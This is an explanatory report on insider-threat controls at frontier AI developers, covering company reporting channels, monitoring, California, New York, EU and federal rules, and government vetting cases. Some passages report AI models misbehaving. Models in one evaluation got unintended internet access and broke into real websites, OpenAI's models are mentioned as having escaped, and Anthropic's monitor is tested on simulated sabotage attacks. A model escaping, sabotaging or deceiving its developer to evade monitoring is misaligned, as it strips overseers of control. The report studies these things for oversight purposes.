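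OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, covers legal and ethical concerns as well as safety, prohibits retaliation and preserves the right of staff to go to public authorities. The company's Preparedness Framework directs employees to the same policy if they suspect a breach of the framework. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, after an outside law firm reviewed the board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman.

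The board's Safety and Security Committee is above these channels. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman, the chief executive, so he helped oversee his own safety decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with a safety concern. This gives it more influence than a purely advisory committee, but delaying a release would not stop a leader from misusing the model inside the company.

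A hotline and a board committee protect staff only if serious reports to the hotline reach the committee. The published commitments leave unclear who decides whether a report about a senior person is serious enough for the committee. At least some warnings did reach the board, according to the people who spoke to Reuters.

### Secret projects and the search for leaks

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a practice called "tenting", which limits knowledge of sensitive methods and products to approved people. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint scanners to control entry to certain rooms, and blocked unapproved internet connections.

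Reuters' later account of OpenAI's shared code store seems to conflict with this, but both accounts could be true if the company separates only its most sensitive work. In that case, the compartments would protect only work that managers recognised as sensitive at the time, not work whose importance became clear later.

The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff had used a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. According to the report, they gave it a news article, and it searched internal documents and staff messages for the same information and suggested who had access to it. No published evidence shows how accurate the tool is or whether it has correctly identified anyone.

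Such a tool could be valuable after a real theft of secrets, because it could quickly narrow down who had seen a document. But like other monitoring software, it can't prove that someone who opened a document also leaked it, and if 300 people have read the document, all of them remain suspects. The greater risk is to legitimate reporting, because a search for someone who sold research to a rival looks much like a search for someone who told a regulator or a journalist about a danger. A company that uses its models this way needs a rule about which leaks it may investigate, and it needs someone other than the executives embarrassed by the leak to apply that rule.

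### What outsiders could confirm

In the best-known estimate, *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading developers at roughly SL3. That would be a small advance on Thiergart's view in 2025 that most were finishing SL2. Both are informed judgements not based on a published inspection. A single overall level can also mislead. Anthropic, for example, seems to have at least one SL4 measure, but its own standard excludes the insiders closest to the weights.

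Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how it monitors Claude Code, its programming assistant. In February 2026, a version of Claude reviewed Claude Code's work for more than 90% of employees. It checked at least 10% of code changes and commands, along with the steps that came before them. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

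In Anthropic's largest test, the reviewer caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. It also caught all 37 attacks in a set from the UK's AI Security Institute, 98% of 46 in another outside set, and all five in a set based on real work. These tests measure how well the system detects an AI model misbehaving, not how well it would detect an employee using the model for something improper. Anthropic also found that employees who reviewed Claude's commands by hand had become less careful, probably because almost every command was harmless. The same could happen to a colleague who approves dozens of proper requests for access.

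That summer, Anthropic's monitoring of stored records still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from ai.rud.is. At the end of August, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced AI agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

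Incidents are stronger evidence than descriptions of controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models improperly. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the models and had used them outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

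Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors took no weights or customer data. However, the company's monitoring had not alerted it to the problem. The case is consistent with the published controls, which protect the weights more strongly than they protect against misuse of a model by people who already work with it.

Anthropic took longer to discover another failure, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's models escaped. No employee had acted maliciously, but an overseer who could miss so many unplanned connections might also miss a single improper one. Mowshowitz still came away with a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic because it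 disclosed so much that it could have kept private. That is a fair point when comparing companies, since one that publishes its failures will look worse than one that hides them.

Independent reviewers have seen more than the public has, though usually for purposes other than checking how companies oversee their employees. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave it non-public evidence, and METR considered the company's security and monitoring. But METR was assessing the danger from the model, and it did not certify that the controls would stop an employee or restrain an executive.

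Anthropic's policy requires a wider outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that matters to the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, can ask for a review at any time, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. It could confirm that the board received its quarterly updates on staff reports, but it is not asked to judge the quality of the investigations behind those updates.

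## What laws and official agreements require

Several governments have turned parts of the companies' voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the power to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union (EU) has stricter rules on stolen model weights and protects more kinds of worker. The US Congress has not yet passed such a law.

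### California's duty to protect weights

SB 53, reproduced by the legal database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not require developers to publish how much computing they used, so outsiders cannot always tell who qualifies. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

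A large developer's framework must describe its practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include executives as well as ordinary staff. But the company's rules largely determine what is unauthorised. If they let the chief executive approve any copy of the weights without anyone else's agreement, a copy made on the chief executive's orders may not breach the framework.

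SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these practices. Companies have a reason to be vague, because the state can enforce a specific promise, such as joint approval for every copy, more easily than a promise of "appropriate safeguards". They may also remove details from the published version to protect security or trade secrets, but they must explain the removal as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

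The duty covers changing or transferring weights, but not stealing research methods or misusing an unrestricted model inside the company. A separate part of the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

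The definition therefore does not cover an executive who directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, however much damage the attack does, because a human is in charge. The attack would still be a crime under other laws.

### What California must be told, and how fast

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

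- Someone accesses, changes or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

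SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state about the theft of model weights unless someone is hurt. If an engineer sold a copy of a frontier model to a foreign government, the copy might have been abroad for months by then. The company may have to report a model that deceives its overseers even if no one has been harmed, but the law does not require it to report an employee who does the same.

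CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary that does not name companies.

### Which employees California protects

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a law and reports it to a public authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to breach its own framework, so section 1102.5 also protects employees in any department who report such a breach.

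SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem.

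It is unclear how many people are covered employees. For this part of the law only, weight theft counts as a critical safety incident if it causes damage to or loss of property, not just injury. LawAI points out that this could cover everyone who works on information security, whereas a narrow reading might cover only a specialist safety team. A court may have to decide. Contractors are outside both groups, even though developers often use them to test models.

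An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues and award legal fees if the employee wins. These rules matter more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

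### The anonymous channel and the accused director

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information points to a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Every month, the company must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done. This requires a system that carries messages both ways without revealing the employee's name, such as a numbered case the employee can log in to.

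At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, this requirement does not apply to that person. The exception is useful, because the other directors must still see the complaint and some may not depend on the accused. But it leaves several openings:

- It removes the duty to show the report to the accused but does not forbid anyone from doing so.
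- The accused person's subordinates may still receive it if they are officers themselves.
- It does not say who investigates, so an accused executive might choose or supervise the investigator.
- It depends on what the employee alleges. A report about a missing log entry would go to every officer, including one whom the investigation later implicates.

Directors may also wait up to three months to see a report, unless the company's own policy is faster.

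LawAI notes that SB 53 does not stop companies from trying to identify someone who reports anonymously, which could be easy if only a few people can use the reporting channel. The law also sets a stricter test for protection from retaliation than for using the channel. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could be identified and punished, and have no claim under SB 53. LawAI adds that employees could be less willing to use a channel run by the company's lawyers or by an executive who might be the subject of a report.

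### New York's faster deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text published by the New York State Senate follows SB 53 closely and repeats SB 53's duty on unreleased weights almost word for word. It requires a company's framework to describe its practices "in detail", which may make vague promises harder to defend.

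New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days after discovery under SB 53. The definition of an incident is the same as in the main part of SB 53, so developers don't automatically have to report a theft of weights to New York either. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Private companies must also disclose who owns 5% or more of them, which could help a regulator see who has influence over the chief executive.

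The final version of New York's RAISE Act left out whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, without California's threshold of 50 casualties.

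### The EU's Code of Practice and whistleblower rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable models with adequate cybersecurity. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

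That chapter deals with insiders more directly than either American law. Signatories must list insider threats among the dangers their security is meant to withstand. They should track every stored copy of unreleased weights, limit access to them, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access. They also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and assign someone to give the board independent assurance that the controls work.

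The Code treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. A signatory must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of the breach.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a theft of weights reportable? | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes, under the Code |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a theft of weights |
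| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Are contractors protected if they report? | No | Yes, under general law | Yes |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. They are for breaches of the AI Act, not of the Code itself.

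Since the same date, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, shareholders and directors if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI criticises SB 53 for lacking that protection, pointing out that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

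The EU Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel and to assign an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the worker what they have done about it within three months of the acknowledgement. The worker may go straight to a public authority instead. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Each member state has written these rules into its own law, and states differ on whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

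The directive has no equivalent of California's quarterly report to directors. It requires impartiality, so an employee has a reason to object if the accused executive runs the investigation, but it does not guarantee that an independent director will hear of the case.

### Federal bills before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the bill that would do most for employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. It went to a Senate committee the same day and was still there in June 2026, when Legisletter last updated its record of the bill, *S. 1792* (2025).

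The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security problems to the government or to a superior. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* highlights that the bill covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, which matters because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not act, sue in federal court. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists the remedies as reinstatement and double back pay, and notes that no contract could waive these rights. AIWI supports the bill but warns that it could still leave out some outside evaluators and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

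The Great American AI Act, a wider draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, also included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The two later split the draft into separate bills and left the protections out of the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out. The bill let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so employees could use the channel, but it would give them no protection for doing so.

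The three main proposals by 4 December 2026 were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Its comparison of the bills covers evaluations, licensing and liability but mentions no protection for staff. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, which could let employees talk to someone who does not answer to the chief executive.

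Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change may not hurt the whistleblower bill's chances, because the bill has sponsors from both parties.

### The White House Accord

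On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The one-page document asks companies to adopt four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and stop them from gaining unintended access to computer systems |
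| An internal team | Checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fixes problems |
| An outside auditor | Assesses independently whether they work |
| An independent board committee | Oversees the controls and receives reports from the team and the auditor |

The structure resembles the one Schuett recommends for internal audit, but the controls apply to the behaviour of models. The accord does not require the team or the auditor to check whether an executive can copy weights or switch off monitoring of staff, and it gives employees no way to reach the board committee. A company could extend the same arrangement to its insider-threat programme, though the accord does not require it.

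The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No published evidence yet shows how any of the four layers works in practice.

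Events at Nvidia raise doubts about the fourth layer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who signed the accord, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. A committee of directors that is independent of management may still face pressure from a government that wants a particular executive to stay.

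### Limits on watching employees

Employers in the United States have wide freedom to monitor their own systems. Federal law generally bans intercepting private communications without consent, which employers usually obtain through a policy that staff accept. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring. California requires employers above a certain size to tell staff what personal data they collect and why, and to collect no more than is reasonably necessary and proportionate. It also generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it.

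Monitoring might reveal some activity that labour law protects. Most private-sector employees, though not managers, have a protected right to act together to improve their working conditions, and employers may not spy on them for doing so. This protection would probably cover a group chat about excessive hours in a security team, but it is less certain to cover a petition about the dangers of a new model.

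Federal law also stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. An employer investigating a specific theft may ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a test, but only under strict conditions. A developer therefore cannot copy every screening method that intelligence agencies use.

EU law requires employers to do more to justify monitoring. An employer needs a lawful basis for it, and consent seldom provides one because an employee can't easily refuse. The employer must tell staff about the monitoring, limit it to what is necessary and, if it is likely to pose high risks to them, assess those risks beforehand. In Germany, a works council elected by the staff has a say in introducing software that can monitor their behaviour. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so software marketed as detecting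 disgruntled employees from their faces or voices is generally unlawful.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, set out similar principles in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An engineer lost his job after his employer read messages he had sent from a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian judges had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. Employers can still read work messages, but they need to give notice, have a good reason and use the least intrusive method that will work.

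None of these rules requires a company to exempt executives. A developer that records every engineer's access to model weights can record the chief executive's access on the same grounds. Recording the chief executive's access may be easier to justify as proportionate, because the chief executive has more power to do harm.

A developer worried about Chinese espionage cannot simply reject applicants of Chinese origin, because US law prohibits discrimination based on national origin. The law also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship. Exceptions apply to some national security jobs and where a law or government contract requires citizenship.

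Under US export controls, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the company may have to ask about nationality before granting access. It must keep that question separate from its decision to hire. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department found that it had combined the two and demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

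The EU's main anti-discrimination directives cover discrimination by ethnic origin but not by nationality. Citizens of other EU countries have separate protection under the rules on free movement. Rejecting a non-EU citizen because of their nationality may therefore be easier to defend in the EU, unless nationality is being used as a proxy for ethnic origin.

Screening people by what they can access, as the SL5 Task Force proposes, is safer and probably more effective. Everyone with access to the model weights would answer the same questions about foreign contacts, debts and outside work, which could also reveal a compromised insider who is a local citizen.

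### When a confidentiality agreement cannot silence a report

A company can legally forbid staff to give its secrets to competitors, friends or, in most cases, journalists, but it cannot use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected report. California's SB 53 bans any rule or contract that stops a covered employee from making disclosures protected under that law. The state's general whistleblower law does the same for any employee who reports a suspected violation to a public authority.

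Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection applies to contractors as well as employees, but it does not cover breaking into a system to find evidence or posting the secret on social media. A separate federal rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible securities violations, such as lying to investors about security.

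In the EU, a worker who makes a protected report is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they reported. No contract can waive these rights.

An unenforceable clause can still deter reporting, because a departing employee who has signed a broad agreement, such as the non-disparagement terms OpenAI once used, may not know which parts a court would reject. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley similarly argued that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements deter current and former staff from reporting. A company can reduce this effect by listing the permitted reports in the agreement.

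### An executive orders an unrecorded copy

Suppose an engineer at a large developer sees signs that an executive has told a colleague to copy a model's weights and leave the copy out of the log. The engineer does not know where the copy went or why the executive wanted it, and nobody has been hurt.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company tell a public authority? | Not under SB 53, unless death or injury follows | Within five days, if it signed the Code and the weights have left its protected systems |
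| Is the engineer protected? | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the copy broke the law | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe it broke the AI Act |
| Is a contractor with the same evidence protected? | No | Yes |
| What must the company do with an internal report? | Give monthly updates and tell directors, except an accused one, within a quarter | Acknowledge it in seven days, follow up impartially and give feedback within three months |
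| Must a public authority investigate? | No | National authorities must follow up on reports they receive |

In California, an engineer's legal protection may depend on the wording of the company's framework. If the framework commits the company to having two people approve and record every copy, the missing record is evidence of a breach, and the law protects an engineer on any team who reports it. If the company commits only to reasonable security, the engineer may have no violation to point to. A covered employee could instead report a catastrophic danger, but it is hard to show that one unexplained copy might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

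The executive may reply that the copy was a confidential backup and that executives have the authority to order one. The engineer doesn't have to disprove this before reporting, because a reasonable belief is enough even if it turns out to be wrong. However, the explanation could persuade the company or the Attorney General that nothing unauthorised happened. The Attorney General is the only official who can seek a penalty under SB 53, and has no duty to open a case.

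In the EU, the main uncertainty is whether the weights have left the company's protected systems. A copy on the executive's own laptop would probably count as a removal, but an unlogged copy on another secure server might not. The unlogged copy would still suggest that the company isn't keeping track of its copies, which the Code requires it to do. The five days also begin only when the company learns of the copy, and the executive who ordered it has no reason to tell anyone.

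Which law applies also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract would normally rely on Californian law, even if the company sells the model in Europe. A colleague in the Paris office who saw the same messages could use the EU rules and report directly to a public authority. Neither set of rules requires the company to suspend the executive's access while it investigates, so the executive could order another copy in the meantime.

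## What government secrecy programmes do and what inquiries found

Governments screened and monitored people who handled dangerous secrets long before AI companies existed. When these controls failed, official inquiries could demand records and question witnesses, so the public knows far more about government failures than about those of private companies. Successes are harder to count because agencies seldom disclose the leaks they prevented.

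### Clearances and continuous vetting

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. In the United States, applicants fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, crimes and past jobs. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines. For example, a debt that an applicant is openly repaying counts against them less than one they concealed.

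A clearance sets the highest level of secret a person may see. To see a particular secret, the person must also need it for their work, a condition officials call "need to know". Computer systems often enforce clearance levels but leave staff to judge who needs to know.

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, and those with Secret clearances every ten. An agency might not hear about an arrest or bankruptcy between reviews. Continuous vetting replaces these reviews with software that regularly checks criminal, financial and other records and alerts investigators to new entries. It can reveal an arrest, but not a private grievance or a change of loyalty.

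DCSA also wants to speed up its checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official saying the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring the results to a human. Faster checks would make it easier to vet thousands of AI workers but would not reveal anything missing from the records.

### The US insider-threat standards

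In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. President Barack Obama responded in October 2011 with an order that required every agency with classified networks to run an insider-threat programme. Under the minimum standards of November 2012, each agency must:

- put a senior official in charge of the programme;
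- combine information from its security, counterintelligence, personnel and computer staff;
- monitor what users do on classified networks;
- train employees to recognise and report warning signs, when they start and every year afterwards.

Combining information from different offices matters because one may know about a disciplinary problem and another about unusual downloads. The standards also cover harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly", as Pistillo and colleagues note, so a programme has to deal with careless employees as well as spies.

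The 2011 order forbids agencies from using these programmes to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. AI companies could adopt the same rule for their own monitoring, though an analyst may not know at first whether a disclosure is protected.

### Reliability programmes for nuclear staff

A clearance mainly concerns whether someone will protect secrets. Reliability programmes also consider whether the person is currently fit to work with nuclear weapons or the material for making them. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program divides the work as follows:

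| Person | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Certified worker | Reports their own problems and any worrying behaviour by other certified workers |
| Supervisor | Reviews each worker every year and immediately removes from sensitive duties anyone they reasonably believe is unreliable |
| Medical staff | Assess each worker's physical and mental health every year |
| Certifying official | Weighs these reviews, drug and alcohol tests and a security check, then decides whether to certify the worker |

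Supervisors look for signs such as uncontrolled anger, recurring money problems, hostility towards colleagues and broken security rules. Removal is temporary at first and does not mean the worker has done anything wrong. The certifying official can reinstate the worker, and anyone who loses certification can contest the decision at a hearing. Supervisors can therefore act on a serious concern even when the grounds are too weak for dismissal.

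The armed forces have a similar programme in which the certifying official is usually a commander. Medical staff must tell that official about conditions or treatment that could affect a person's reliability. The rule can let the official spot a danger early, but it may also discourage people from seeking help.

In 2014 the Air Force discovered that more than 90 missile-launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were implicated in cheating on proficiency tests. Investigators found the cheating by chance while looking into drug use. The programme had certified these officers as reliable and required them to report one another. An Air Force inquiry blamed the cheating partly on leaders who pressured officers to get perfect scores. Nine commanders lost their posts and the head of the missile wing resigned. A duty to report colleagues may expose one person who behaves strangely, but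 it is much less useful when a whole group breaks a rule and superiors reward the results.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts. Both people must be certified, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. A second approver at an AI company who doesn't understand a request to move model weights would not meet this standard.

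Bunn and Sagan (2014) warn in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders can work together. In one database of crimes at guarded sites, about 10% involved such conspiracies. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Coercion can also defeat the rule. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to open the vault together, so the thieves kidnapped their families to force them to help. Screening cannot prevent this, because the managers may have been trustworthy beforehand.

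The rule does not apply to the US president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Launch crews check that the order is authentic, but not whether the president should have given it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

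### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computers on the night shift for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts. His job required a Top Secret clearance because the computers carried classified reports. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he had met on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21.

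His superiors had already recorded several warnings:

| Date | What people saw | What superiors did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | He took notes on classified intelligence | Told him to stop taking notes |
| October 2022 | He asked very specific questions at a briefing, which suggested he was still reading intelligence reports | Told him to stop and suggested he could retrain for intelligence work |
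| January 2023 | He was looking at intelligence unrelated to his job | Recorded the incident but let him keep his access |

On one occasion, people confronted him about a note he had written but never checked what it said or whether he had shredded it.

The Air Force's inspector general, who investigated the unit separately from the criminal case, found that some members knew of as many as four incidents. A smaller number knew more and deliberately withheld some details from security officials because they feared the officials would "overreact". The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. The inspector general reached that conclusion in hindsight, but the concerns were on record at the time.

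The inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was disclosing secrets, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. They knew only that he was looking for intelligence he did not need. They treated this mainly as a disciplinary matter, although it was also a security warning.

Several other failures made the leak easier:

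- Night-shift staff sometimes worked alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.
- Leaders gave computer staff intelligence briefings to help them understand the unit's mission, which made it harder to tell a technician that a report was none of their business.
- The unit had inconsistent guidance on reporting security incidents, and its process for disciplining people was slow and ineffective.
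- The unit did not receive the results of Teixeira's background investigation, which might have made his superiors take the later incidents more seriously.

Beginning in September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the wing's intelligence group, received administrative action. Two lower-ranking commanders whom the Air Force had already suspended lost their posts permanently. Other units took over the intelligence group's mission. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six charges and received a 15-year prison sentence in November 2024.

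The Air Force held three levels of command responsible for a junior airman's crime, although it did not accuse those commanders of helping him. It did so only after the leak. Until then, the people who knew most could decide how much to tell security officials. A company could remove that choice by automatically sending every repeated access violation to the security team, and by letting the team suspend access without first recommending dismissal.

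### Edward Snowden and system administrators

Edward Snowden worked as a system administrator for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Some people regard him as a whistleblower and others as a traitor. His case exposed a security problem, which is that administrators need wide access to keep systems running and may also control the systems that record their own actions.

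After one of the most damaging leaks in its history, the NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 administrators with automation. Three years later, in 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of users with special privileges or fully introduced software to monitor them. The NSA had not finished the work despite the leak and its large budget, so an AI company's announcement of similar controls is weak evidence that they are in place.

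### Why organisations miss warning signs

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from insider cases at nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and elsewhere. The cases show that organisations with very different jobs make similar mistakes. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security had failed, so their work does not show how often security succeeds.

Managers often assume that carefully selected staff are loyal. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi refused, for political reasons, to move Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her residence, and in 1984 two of her bodyguards assassinated her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals purely for personal or political reasons.

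People may fail to act on even an obvious warning if passing it on is troublesome. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombing for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing him would have required a slow, burdensome process, and the Army needed psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Others knew he would soon move to another base, where other officers would be responsible for him.

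Hasan's written evaluations stayed positive. An official on an FBI-led terrorism task force who reviewed his emails to a known extremist checked these evaluations but did not interview Hasan or his colleagues. Two of the task force's offices each believed the other was monitoring his messages. At an AI company, a favourable performance review could similarly reassure an investigator who does not know that the manager left out a security concern.

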